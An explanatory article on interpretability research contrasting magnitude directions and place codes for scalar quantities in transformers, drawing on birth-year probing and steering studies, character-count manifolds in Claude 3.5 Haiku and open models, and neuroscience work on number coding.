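# Place codes and magnitude directions: two ways transformers represent scalar quantities

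## Two ways to store a quantity in an activation vector

A language model produces text by predicting it one piece at a time, and many of its predictions depend on scalar quantities, which are quantities that a single number can describe. For example, a model needs a running count of characters to break lines correctly in fixed-width text, and two birth years to determine which of two people was born first. Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that hold their intermediate results as long lists of numbers. No entry in those lists is labeled "count" or "year", so finding a quantity requires working out how training has distributed it over the list.

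Researchers have found two patterns. With a magnitude direction, the list moves steadily along one fixed direction as the quantity grows, like the rising column in a thermometer. With a place code, each value has its own location on a curve, so neighbouring values have similar lists and distant values do not. The hour hand of a clock works this way, because its angle gives the hour and its length is irrelevant. A researcher can recover the number from either code, but the codes differ in how finely they separate values over a long range, how a network can compare two quantities, and what happens to the value when someone edits the list.

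### Vectors inside a transformer

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called the activation vector. A list of *d* numbers is also an arrow in *d*-dimensional space, with a direction and a length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The dot product of two vectors, a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

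Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Before each part of a layer processes the vector, a normalisation step rescales it to a roughly standard length, so that part responds to the vector's direction and hardly at all to its original length.

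Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by one learned matrix to get a query, and the vectors of the current and earlier tokens by another to get keys. The attention score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of query and key. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and gathers information from the tokens in those proportions. A head can compare quantities at two tokens only through this dot product, so the result depends on how the network stores each quantity.

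The simplest way to read a quantity from these vectors is with a linear probe, a regression fitted on tokens whose value x is known. Fitting chooses weights w and a constant b that bring w·h + b as close as possible to x, where h is the activation vector. (A probe can also be a classifier, with one output per value.) Principal component analysis does not fit a target. It finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. If two components account for nearly all the variation, the vectors lie close to a plane. For a scalar quantity, researchers often run this analysis on the value means. Each value mean is the average activation vector over all tokens at which the quantity has a given value. Averaging removes most of what those tokens do not share.

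A sparse autoencoder is itself a small trained model. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give the quantity that training minimises as

‖h − D·ReLU(E·h)‖² + λ·(number of active entries).

The matrix E produces one reading per dictionary entry, ReLU sets negative readings to zero, the columns of D are the directions, and λ is the penalty for each active entry. In practice, training uses a smoother penalty because a plain count of active entries provides no useful gradient. A feature is a dictionary entry together with its direction and activity. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that spans several layers.

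### The two codes

Let h(x) be the value mean for x. A magnitude direction is a code of the form

h(x) = h₀ + f(x)·v,

where h₀ is a fixed vector, v is a fixed direction, and f is monotone, which means that it only rises or only falls. The function need not be x itself. With f(x) = log x the large values crowd together, and the code still runs along one line.

A place code has the form

h(x) = h₀ + g(x),

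where g traces a curve on which the similarity of g(x) and g(y) falls off as x and y move apart. The condition on similarity does the work in this definition, since g(x) = f(x)·v would otherwise fit the formula too. When a network packs a long curve into few dimensions, the similarity can rebound at larger distances, an effect known as ringing.

We can illustrate both methods with five values in two dimensions, setting h₀ = 0 in each case. The magnitude direction uses f(x) = x and v = (0.6, 0.8). The place code puts the values 45 degrees apart on a half circle.

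| Value | Magnitude direction | Place code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (2.4, 3.2) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| 5 | (3.0, 4.0) | (−1, 0) |

The vectors along the magnitude direction have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and every pair has a cosine similarity of 1. On the half circle, every vector has length 1, and the cosine similarity falls as the values get further apart, from 0.71 for neighbours to 0 for values two apart, −0.71 for three apart and −1 for four apart.

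A vector's length means different things in the two codes. Doubling the magnitude vector for 2 gives (2.4, 3.2), which is the vector for 4, while doubling the place vector for 2 gives (1.41, 1.41), which still represents 2, but more strongly. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) interpret a place code this way in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how a language model counts the characters in a line. They take the model's estimate from the nearest point on the curve, and its confidence in that estimate from the length of the activation's projection into the space the curve occupies.

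Mixing two values shows why the length of a place-code vector can reasonably be read as confidence. Under the magnitude direction, an even mixture of 2 and 4 is (1.8, 2.4), which is exactly the vector for 3 and carries no sign of uncertainty. Under the place code, the mixture is (0, 0.71), which points at 3 but is shorter than full length. An even mixture of 1 and 5 cancels to zero under the place code.

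In a place code, the length of the offset from h₀ can also indicate whether the quantity applies at a token. A fuller formula for the code is h₀ + m·g(x), where the strength m drops to zero at tokens where it does not. A magnitude direction with f(0) = 0 cannot represent this distinction, because a count of zero and the absence of a count give the same vector.

Normalisation also affects the two codes differently. Rescaling the five magnitude vectors in the table to length 1 turns them all into (0.6, 0.8), which erases the value. Real activations keep the value because h₀ is not zero. With h₀ = (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to v, the five rescaled vectors point 45, 63, 72, 76 and 79 degrees away from h₀ (the angle whose tangent is x). The values remain distinct, but the larger ones are closer together. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the line's projection onto the sphere covers at most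 180 degrees, however long the line is. Normalisation leaves the half circle unchanged because its points already have length 1.

### One number, several dimensions

One number is enough to locate a point on a curve, so a curve has an intrinsic dimension of one. Its embedding dimension is the number of dimensions it occupies, which is two for the half circle and three for a corkscrew. For a magnitude direction, both are one. A network could instead give each of N values its own orthogonal dimension. Gurnee and colleagues consider this inefficient and fragile under noise, but they also think a single dimension is not expressive enough. The place codes they describe have an embedding dimension between one and N, and far closer to one.

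The word "linear" causes confusion here because it has two senses. Much work on language models has assumed that a network represents each concept along its own line. Engels and colleagues found days of the week and months of the year arranged in order around circles in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They consider these circles linear in the sense that each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, but not in the sense that the subspace is a single line.

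Two magnitude directions can also span a plane, as latitude and longitude might, so a two-dimensional feature is not necessarily a place code. Engels and colleagues therefore count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds. The half circle cannot be split into independent parts because its first coordinate determines its second.

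A place code also has a second description, as a family of features. Take the five place vectors in the table as the directions of five features, and let each feature's activity be its dot product with the activation, with negative results set to zero. As the value runs from 1 to 5, the third feature gives 0, 0.71, 1, 0.71, 0. That series is its tuning curve, the average response plotted against the quantity, and it has a peak at 3. The other features peak at their own values and overlap with their neighbours. Whether one speaks of a point moving along a curve or of features switching on and off in turn, the object is the same. No feature of this kind can have a peak on a pure magnitude direction: the dot product of any vector u with h(x) is u·h₀ + f(x)(u·v), which only rises, only falls or stays constant. (Normalisation can spoil the rule, because it bends the line into an arc.)

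Chris Olah and Josh Batson set out the options for an angle in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). A vision network that needs the orientation of a curve could use one neuron whose activity is the angle, or two neurons for its sine and cosine. Earlier work on a real network had instead found about ten neurons, each responding to its own range of orientations. In the terms used here, the single neuron is a magnitude direction, while the pair and the group of ten are place codes of different embedding dimension. In the toy data that Olah and Batson built to study the choice, the feature for angle φ responds to an input at angle θ with strength

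m·cos((φ − θ)/ℓ),

and with zero once |φ − θ| exceeds ℓπ/2. Here m is the strength of the input and ℓ the width of the tuning. With m = ℓ = 1 the formula gives the tuning curves of the half circle, and a smaller ℓ gives narrower peaks. They called their results extremely preliminary, but the formula separates neatly the strength of a signal from the value it carries.

One entry of the vector is not enough to identify the code. In the half circle, the first entry decreases throughout (1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1), while the second has a peak. A linear probe on the first entry alone accounts for 98 per cent of the variance in the values, even though they lie on a half circle. The values deviate from their mean by −2 to 2, and the squares of these deviations sum to 10. The squares of the entries sum to 3, and the products of the deviations and entries sum to −5.41, so the share of variance explained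 is 5.41² / (10 × 3) = 0.98.

### Where the names come from

The place code takes its name from neuroscience. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, recorded from 76 units, roughly single nerve cells, in and around the hippocampus of 23 rats. Eight of them fired only, or most, when the rat was in one part of a small platform and facing one way. O'Keefe later named such cells place cells. Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, found similar tuning to number in monkeys trained to remember how many items a display had shown, from one to five. Of 352 cells in the prefrontal cortex, 131 had a preferred number while the display was visible and 111 had one during the delay afterward. A cell's activity declined progressively with distance from its preferred number, and the tuning curves were wider for larger numbers. Nieder and Merten, in *A Labeled-Line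 Code for Small and Large Numerosities*, call this a labeled-line code, and the literature also calls it a place code.

The alternative to a place code is a summation code, which Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, define as one in which each neuron fires steadily more, or steadily less, as the number grows, so that the number can be recovered from the pooled activity. Verguts and Fias had used such units in a 2004 network model, as an intermediate stage that feeds units tuned to single numbers. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, then found such cells in monkeys. They showed the monkeys between 2 and 32 dots and recorded 57 neurons in a region of the parietal cortex, of which 14 fired more as the number grew and 17 fired less. If the activity of these 31 neurons is written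 as a vector, it moves roughly along one direction with 14 positive entries and 17 negative ones. The path is not exactly straight because the neurons follow different monotone functions of the number. The falling cells followed the logarithm of the number slightly better than the number itself, while for the rising cells neither fit was clearly better.

The two codes can coexist in one brain. Roitman and colleagues suggest that their monotone cells provide input to the tuned ones, as in the model by Verguts and Fias, but a Collège de France text, *mathematical model of digital decision making*, cautions that the evidence for the two populations came from different laboratories, animals and tasks. *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* describes reports of both monotone coding of vibration frequency and tuned coding of number in the same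 part of the monkey's prefrontal cortex, though this does not show that a single quantity is stored in both codes. Artificial networks can develop the summation code without being trained to count. In *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder only to reproduce images of 1 to 50 squares. The images were ordered by number along the first principal component of its internal code, and most of its units went through their full range of activity between 1 and 50.

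## A documented case of each: years of birth and characters in a line

Several language models from 2023 represent a person's year of birth in a form that fits a magnitude direction. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, represents the number of characters so far in a line of text with a place code. The evidence for the place code is considerably stronger, partly because the methods researchers used on birth years would probably have missed a curved representation.

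### Finding the birth year

The first evidence on years came from linear probes. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of about 37,500 historical figures through Meta's Llama 2 models. In the largest model, a linear probe predicted the year of death with an R² of 0.835, meaning that its predictions accounted for 83.5% of the variance. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, reached only 0.839. They took this as strong evidence for a linear code, but warned that a probe can read information the model never uses.

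Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested whether the model uses a magnitude direction as well as whether it has one. For each of six numeric properties in Wikidata, a public database of facts, they sampled 1,000 well-known people or places and asked the model about each one, for example what year the philosopher Karl Popper was born. They recorded the model's answer and the activation vector at the last token of the name, about 30 per cent of the way through the layers. They then used regression to predict the model's answer from the vector, whether or not that answer was true.

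They used partial least squares, a regression method that builds its prediction from a few directions. X contains the activation vectors, one row per person, and y contains the stated years, both with their averages subtracted. The first direction is the unit vector w₁ whose projections Xw₁ have the largest covariance with y, so it is proportional to Xᵀy. The method subtracts from X the part those projections account for, finds the next direction the same way from the remainder, and continues until it has k directions. The prediction comes from an ordinary regression of y on the k sets of projections.

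Principal component analysis does not take birth year into account. Suppose that one entry of the vector ranges from −10 to 10 independently of birth year, while another ranges from −1 to 1 in step with it. The first principal component mostly follows the first entry. Partial least squares gives that entry almost no weight, because it does not covary with birth year. Heinzerling and Inui needed between 2 and 17 partial least squares components for their best fits, compared with the 50 to 100 principal components that they attribute to Gurnee and Tegmark.

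In Llama 2 13B, whose activation vectors have 5,120 entries, seven components predicted the stated birth year with an R² of 0.91. The fit failed when the years were shuffled among the people. Three other models gave similar results, though Falcon 7B's fit was somewhat worse.

| Model | Best R² for birth year | Components at best R² | Components for 95% of best R² | R² with one component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
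| Falcon 7B | 0.75 | 4 | 2 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 4 | 3 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 11 | 6 | 0.45–0.54 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.91 | 7 | 4 | 0.46–0.55 |

The last column is inferred from the number of components Heinzerling and Inui list for each fraction of the best fit. In Llama 2 13B, one component reaches at least 50 but less than 60 per cent of the best fit's R² of 0.91, so its own R² lies between 0.46 and 0.55.

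One component is therefore never enough, and Heinzerling and Inui use "direction" for any low-dimensional subspace, including those with several dimensions. Needing several components does not show that the years lie on a curve, because partial least squares always ends with a prediction of the form w·h + b, which depends only on the activation's position along a single direction. The later components may only cancel irrelevant variation that overlaps with the first. The good fit does not rule out a curve either, since a linear probe can also score highly on points along a half circle.

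### Moving the birth year

To test whether the model uses these directions, Heinzerling and Inui shifted the activations and recorded how the answers changed. For a component with direction u, they added α·u to the activation vector, using 80 values of α that covered the range in the training data. They made the same change in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the end of the name, partly because later layers can repair a change made in only one place. They scored the result with the Spearman correlation between α and the year in the model's answer. This correlation uses only rank order, so it is high when the year keeps rising with α, even if it rises in jumps.

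Without any edit, Llama 2 13B correctly gave 1902 as Popper's year of birth. Pushing his activation up the fifth component produced 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and 2012, and pushing it down produced 1882 and then 1880. The Spearman correlation was 0.98, but the 21 settings that Heinzerling and Inui print for this component contain only eight different years, and the answer rose by up to 110 years but fell by no more than 22. The first component, which correlates best with the year, gave less orderly results. As the activation was pushed down, the model answered 1619 at four settings in a row and then returned to 1888. The sixth component hardly worked, with a correlation of 0.39.

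The average correlation for birth year in Llama 2 13B was 0.84 across 100 people not used to fit the regression. It was 0.90 for the start of a person's working life, 0.88 for the elevation of a place, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. (Longitude wraps around at 180 degrees, so no direction could be monotone over its whole range.) The result for elevation is surprising because the regression had predicted it worst of the six original properties, with an R² of 0.43, so a direction can evidently be effective at changing a quantity even if it predicts that quantity poorly.

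The answers can also stay in order but change by very uneven amounts. The model gave the population of Zittau, a German town, as 40,000. A strong push downward lowered this to 12,000, while pushes upward raised it in a few jumps to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, about the populations of China and the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model is more likely to output numerals that are frequent in its training text, and they conclude that the activation space is monotone in this direction but not linear.

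The edits also had large side effects. Pushing along the birth-year direction moved the stated year of death with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is expected, since people born later usually die later, but the edits also affected properties with no such link. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the property that an edit targeted and 0.53 for the others, so the directions were barely specific. In Llama 2 13B, the figures were 0.85 and 0.58. The 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the separate scores for longitude and population, and presumably comes from a different way of averaging. Heinzerling and Inui hypothesize that the smaller model has a shared subspace running from small to large, which the context turns into years, metres or inhabitants, and that the larger model adds more specific subspaces.

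Heinzerling and Inui also used only well-known entities and English questions. They chose the layers and tokens for all their edits by finding where birth-year edits worked best, which may inflate the birth-year result. They thought edits along one dimension were probably too simple for quantities that were spread over several dimensions in their regressions.

### Later work on years and ages

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, including Heinzerling and Inui, continued this work in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2025). They used the same regression to study whether models use such subspaces to compare two people's ages, for example when asked whether Cristiano was born before Messi.

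Other work suggests that years may lie on a curve after all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues examined the vectors for historical years in large language models and in word embeddings, which are simple models that give each word one fixed vector (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026). In both, the years form an open curve with ripples. The researchers attribute this shape to the way that years close in time occur together in text. With time running from x = −1 to x = 1, their theory gives the principal components, up to a constant and a scale, as sin(k₁x), cos(k₂x), sin(k₃x) and so on, with frequencies rising and amplitudes falling from one component to the next.

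A linear probe can still read the year from this curve, mostly from the slow first component. As an illustration, suppose that the association between two years in the text falls by a factor of e over half the period. The theory's condition for the first frequency is then k₁ = π − arctan(k₁), which gives k₁ = 2.03. The component sin(2.03x) rises only between x = −0.77 and x = 0.77 and bends back at both ends, so it is not even monotone. A straight-line prediction of x from this component alone nevertheless has, with all integrals from −1 to 1,

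R² = (∫x·sin(k₁x)dx)² / (∫x²dx · ∫sin²(k₁x)dx) = 0.872² / (0.667 × 1.195) = 0.95.

An R² of 0.91 for birth years is therefore compatible with a curve of this kind. But Karkada and colleagues studied years as words, whereas the model retrieves Popper's year of birth at his name, and the two representations may have different shapes. Heinzerling and Inui plotted individual people on the first two components of their regression, and the years increased steadily across the plot. This is weak evidence against a curve, because the regression selects components for how well they track the year. A better test would use value means for the people born in each year, without selecting components this way.

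*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) covers the years 1990 to 2024 in five languages and three date formats. Besides fitting a linear readout, it connects the mean vectors of successive years with line segments and checks whether the segments point the same way. This check could help distinguish a straight line from a curve. The segments all point the same way on a straight line, but on the half circle with five values, the first and last differ in direction by 135 degrees.

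*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) covers ages, which are closely related to birth years, as well as letters, weekdays and months. In these tasks, distances along a curve through the activations matched differences in the model's behaviour better than straight-line distances did. The birth-year direction is therefore best taken as a demonstration that one can push a recalled quantity up and down along a line. It is an open question whether that line is the model's whole representation of birth years.

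### Counting characters in a line

Source code, e-mail archives and court rulings often have a fixed line width. Gurnee and colleagues, who first published their study in October 2025, give an example with lines of at most 50 characters. The current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the line has to break before that word. If the sentence is about tin instead, the line reaches 46 characters and the word fits. The model's input tokens don't include their lengths, so it has to learn how long each one is and keep a running total.

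For the main experiments, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width. They looked for a representation of the number of characters since the last line break, including those of the current token.

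Using many line widths helps distinguish the character count from the space left in the line. At a count of 42, a line has 8 characters left if its width is 50 and 108 left if its width is 150. The two are harder to distinguish at high counts, because eleven of the 28 widths allow a count of 100 but only the widest allows a count above 145.

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, higher than any R² in the birth-year study. On this evidence alone, a magnitude direction would appear to represent the count very well.

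The value means for character count have a different shape. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and ran a principal component analysis on the averages. It took six components to account for 95 per cent of the variance, whereas a magnitude direction would need one. The averages follow roughly a corkscrew in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. Their cosine similarities also show ringing, turning negative for counts some way apart and positive again for counts further apart.

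Gurnee and colleagues had found this curve by studying features. They used a crosscoder with 10 million features and calculated each feature's average activity at each count. Ten features had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Two of them are active on the word "called" in the aluminum example, one responding to counts of about 35 to 55 and the other to counts of about 45 to 65. At most counts two neighbouring features are active together, and the tuning curves cover wider ranges as the count grows (dilation). When the researchers rebuilt the activations from these ten features alone, the averages stayed close to the original curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

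Crosscoders of three sizes gave similar tuning curves, so the division into ten features does not seem to be specific to one dictionary. Some features did divide further by line width. Of three that respond to counts between roughly 20 and 45, one is active at every width, one responds more strongly on wide lines, and one responds more strongly to tokens near the end of the line. The dictionary's features therefore do not entirely separate the count from the line width.

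Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classifier with 150 outputs, one for each count. Its root mean squared error was 5 characters, consistent with the width of the tuning curves. The linear probe is about as accurate, by a rough calculation that assumes each width supplies the same number of tokens and counts are spread evenly along each line. For width k, the average count is then about k/2 and the average squared count about k²/3. Over the 28 widths these average 41.25 and 2,812.5, so the variance is 2,812.5 − 41.25² ≈ 1,111 and the standard deviation is about 33 characters. The linear probe's R² of 0.985 therefore implies a typical error of 33 × √(1 − 0.985), or about 4 characters. Both probes read the count to within a few characters, but their accuracy doesn't show whether the count is represented along a line or a curve.

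The model uses the curve. Substituting the value mean of another count changes where the model breaks the line, and some attention heads compare the count with the line width to detect when the line is about to end.

### How the curve forms

The model builds the count in its first two layers, mainly through attention heads. The heads' outputs affect the count four times as much as the outputs of the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. Five heads in layer 0 give a count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the two layers raise it to 0.97.

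Near the start of a line, each of these heads attends only to the last line break. After a certain number of tokens, which differs from head to head, it begins to spread its attention over the recent tokens instead. The amount of attention left on the break therefore gives a rough count of tokens. The head converts this count to characters at about four per token and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

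One head in layer 0 attends to the line break for about four tokens, and during that time it adds to the directions for counts of 5 to 20 and subtracts from those for 30 to 80. Its attention has left the break completely only after at least eight tokens or so, and it then adds to the direction for a count of about 40. If the tokens it attends to are short, its output shifts toward counts of 10 to 35 and away from those above 40. Long tokens have the opposite effect.

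Each of these layer 0 heads writes almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the residual stream adds their outputs. This loosely resembles the 2004 network model by Verguts and Fias, in which monotone units feed tuned ones. The heads in layer 1 can read the first estimate and refine it, and their outputs are already curved. Over the next few layers, the similarity between neighbouring counts becomes more sharply peaked and the ringing gets stronger.

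### The same count in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot inspect its activations. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of the work on models that anyone can download. The team took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them at 150 characters, and fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer. They then ran a principal component analysis on the value means from the layer where the probe did best.

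The table adds an estimate of each probe's typical error. If counts are spread evenly over a line of 150 characters, their standard deviation is 150/√12, or 43.3 characters, and the error is 43.3 × √(1 − R²).

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Typical error (characters) | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 16 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 17 | 95.3% |
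| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 20 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 22 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 23 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 31 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 35 | 78.8% |

These errors are several times larger than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the best layers come later. Three components account for 93.9 to 98.2 per cent of the variance in the value means in every model except GPT-2, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku it takes six to account for 95 per cent. In most of the models with a high R², the means trace a smooth path in the order of the counts.

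T-Tech also looked for features in published sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. Many of the features that vary most with the character count have hill-shaped tuning curves. One in Llama-3.1-8B peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma-2-9B near 69. The peaks of the top 20 features in each model cover almost the whole line, as expected from a place code, although the tuning in GPT-2 is less clean.

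The probe's R² does not track how well a model breaks lines. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent of the line breaks correctly and Pythia-160m only 36.1 per cent, yet the probe did slightly better on the smaller model. The Gemma-3 models scored between 63.9 and 75.1 per cent, although Gemma-3-4B has the second-lowest R² in the table. Accuracy does not consistently rise with model size either. GPT-2-XL is larger than Pythia-410m but predicted only 19.7 per cent correctly. T-Tech attributes the variation in accuracy mostly to differences in training data and how much formatted text it contains.

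A more basic limitation of the experiment is that every line has the same width. If p is the count, the space remaining is r = 150 − p. A probe that predicts p as w·h + b therefore also predicts r as −w·h + (150 − b), with errors of the same size and the same R². The value means for the two quantities are the same vectors under different labels. The feature in Llama-3.1-8B that peaks near 62 characters from the start could equally be a feature that peaks near 88 characters from the end.

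The shape of the curve leaves the same ambiguity. In the plane of the first two components, the value means for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B turn through a full circle in about 155 characters, which is close to the line width. The curve could reflect the count, the space remaining or the fraction of the line already filled. Wrapping the documents at a second width would help separate these possibilities. With lines of 100 characters, the feature in Llama-3.1-8B should still peak near 62 if it responds to the count, near 12 if it responds to the space remaining, and near 41 if it responds to the fraction.

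## How precision and range depend on the number of dimensions

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a character count, which is a single number, on a curve that bends through about six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues' explanation is that a line doesn't have enough room. One character can determine whether the next word fits, so the model must separate adjacent counts anywhere from 1 to about 150. A magnitude direction that spaces N values evenly at a distance d needs a length of (N − 1)d. The spacing has to exceed the noise in the activations, or later layers will confuse neighbouring counts. But spacing the counts that far apart would make the vector for 150 far longer than the vector for 1, which Gurnee and colleagues consider a problem for transformer computations.

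The requirement that spacing exceed the noise is a soft threshold, because errors become gradually rarer as the spacing grows. Suppose that noise adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every entry of the vector. Only the error along the line joining two values affects the choice between them, so picking the nearer one is wrong with probability Φ(−d/(2σ)), where d is the distance between the two values and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probability is 31 per cent for a spacing of σ, 16 per cent for 2σ and 2 per cent for 4σ.

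Normalisation, which leaves a line at most half a turn, makes matters worse. An equal share for each of the 149 gaps between 150 values would be 0.021 radians, but a straight line cannot divide the angle equally. If the line passes the origin at a distance a, a value that lies a distance s from the line's nearest point has an angle of arctan(s/a), and a small step d changes that angle by about

d·a / (a² + s²).

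The angular steps are therefore largest in the middle of the line and smallest at its ends. A line closer to the origin uses more of the half-turn but crowds its end values together. The smallest step is largest when the distance a is half the line's length. The line then covers only a quarter turn, with steps of 0.013 radians in the middle and 0.007 at the ends. Doubling both the length and a doesn't change these angles and only makes the rest of the vector smaller by comparison.

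### What more dimensions add

A curve can use the same space better. To see by how much, take 150 values and allow no vector to be longer than 1. (The numbers that follow are illustrations and do not describe any particular model.) A straight segment through the origin has a length of 2, so its spacing is 2/149 = 0.013. On a full circle, the spacing is 2·sin(π/150) = 0.042. Three sine-cosine pairs give a curve in six dimensions,

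g(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t, sin 3t) / √3,

where t rises by 2π/150 = 0.0419 from one value to the next. Every vector on it has length 1. The curve moves √((1² + 2² + 3²)/3) = 2.16 times as fast as the circle does, because the second and third pairs turn two and three times as fast as the first. Its spacing is therefore about 0.090.

With m pairs of equal amplitude, the factor 2.16 becomes √((m + 1)(2m + 1)/6), which grows roughly in proportion to m. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong choices between two neighbours when σ is 0.02.

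| Code | Dimensions | Spacing | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | 1 | 0.013 | 37% |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 | 15% |
| Two pairs | 4 | 0.066 | 5% |
| Three pairs | 6 | 0.090 | 1% |
| Five pairs | 10 | 0.139 | 0.03% |
| One dimension per value | 150 | 1.414 | practically none |

The curves built from sines and cosines are all closed loops, so a full turn puts the values 1 and 150 next to each other. That suits months, but an open range such as a character count has to cover less than a full turn. On the circle, leaving a quarter turn unused puts the two end vectors at right angles and reduces the spacing to 0.032. With three pairs, leaving only an eighth of a turn unused puts them at right angles and leaves a spacing of 0.080.

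Higher frequencies can give more precision with fewer dimensions, but they can also make distant values easier to confuse. Two pairs at frequencies 1 and 10, again with equal amplitude, put neighbours 0.30 apart in four dimensions. The fast pair repeats every 15 values, so the vectors for 42 and 57 differ only in the slow pair and are 0.44 apart. With σ = 0.1, a choice between 42 and 43 is wrong 7 per cent of the time and a choice between 42 and 57 about 1.4 per cent of the time, but the second error is fifteen times as large. *Multi-Scale Codes in the Nervous System* (2013) describes the same problem in simulated groups of neurons that encode a quantity at several scales, where these catastrophic errors become more common as the safety margin between the scales shrinks.

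Kim, Fiete and Schwab (2020), in *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes*, worked out how far it pays to lengthen a curve. They considered N neurons arranged around a ring, each with a peaked tuning curve of width w. Narrower tuning curves make the path of the neurons' joint activity longer, which reduces small errors. They also bring the path closer to the point where no neuron fires, and there a decoder can only guess. The mean squared error is approximately

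(w/αN)·(1 − p₀) + β·p₀.

p₀ is the probability that no neuron fires, β is the squared error of a random guess, and α depends on the firing rate and the observation time. Since p₀ falls exponentially with N·w, the best width shrinks in proportion to (ln N)/N. Analyzing only small errors would give a width proportional to 1/N, which is too narrow. Simulations with 64 to 2,048 neurons agreed with the formula. Transformers do not fire random spikes, so the exact rate may not apply to them, but any code of limited size has the same trade-off between small errors and gross ones.

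Extra dimensions may also let a network read more functions of x from its activations, whether or not those activations are noisy. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) starts from the fact that a network layer reads its input largely through dot products. A magnitude direction supplies only f(x) this way. The paper gives each power of x its own dimension, so that a dot product can produce any polynomial up to degree p, and adds one more dimension to keep the vectors at length 1, for a total of p + 2. With three sine-cosine pairs, a dot product can produce a peak at any chosen value, which also helps an attention head match one count with another. On this account, a network would use curved representations even if its activations had no noise, so we can't tell why a model uses extra dimensions just by counting them.

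Some evidence does link the number of dimensions to range. Claude 3.5 Haiku also represents the number of characters left in the line, which Gurnee and colleagues studied for values below 40. Two components account for 92 per cent of its variance, whereas the full count needs six for a similar share. They attribute the difference to the shorter range. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since 40 values on a circle of radius 1 have a spacing of 0.157, wider than 150 values get from three pairs of dimensions. But range cannot be the only factor, because *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that the row number in a table takes three or four components in Gemma models and one in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B.

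### Ringing

Packing a long curve into few dimensions causes ringing, where the similarity between two values falls and then partly rises again as they move farther apart. For the three-pair curve, the cosine similarity of two values an angle t apart is (cos t + cos 2t + cos 3t)/3. For the circle, it is cos t.

| Values apart (of 150) | Angle | Circle | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
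| 5 | 12° | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 24° | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 36° | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 48° | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 60° | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 30 | 72° | 0.31 | −0.44 |
| 40 | 96° | −0.10 | −0.26 |
| 50 | 120° | −0.50 | 0.00 |
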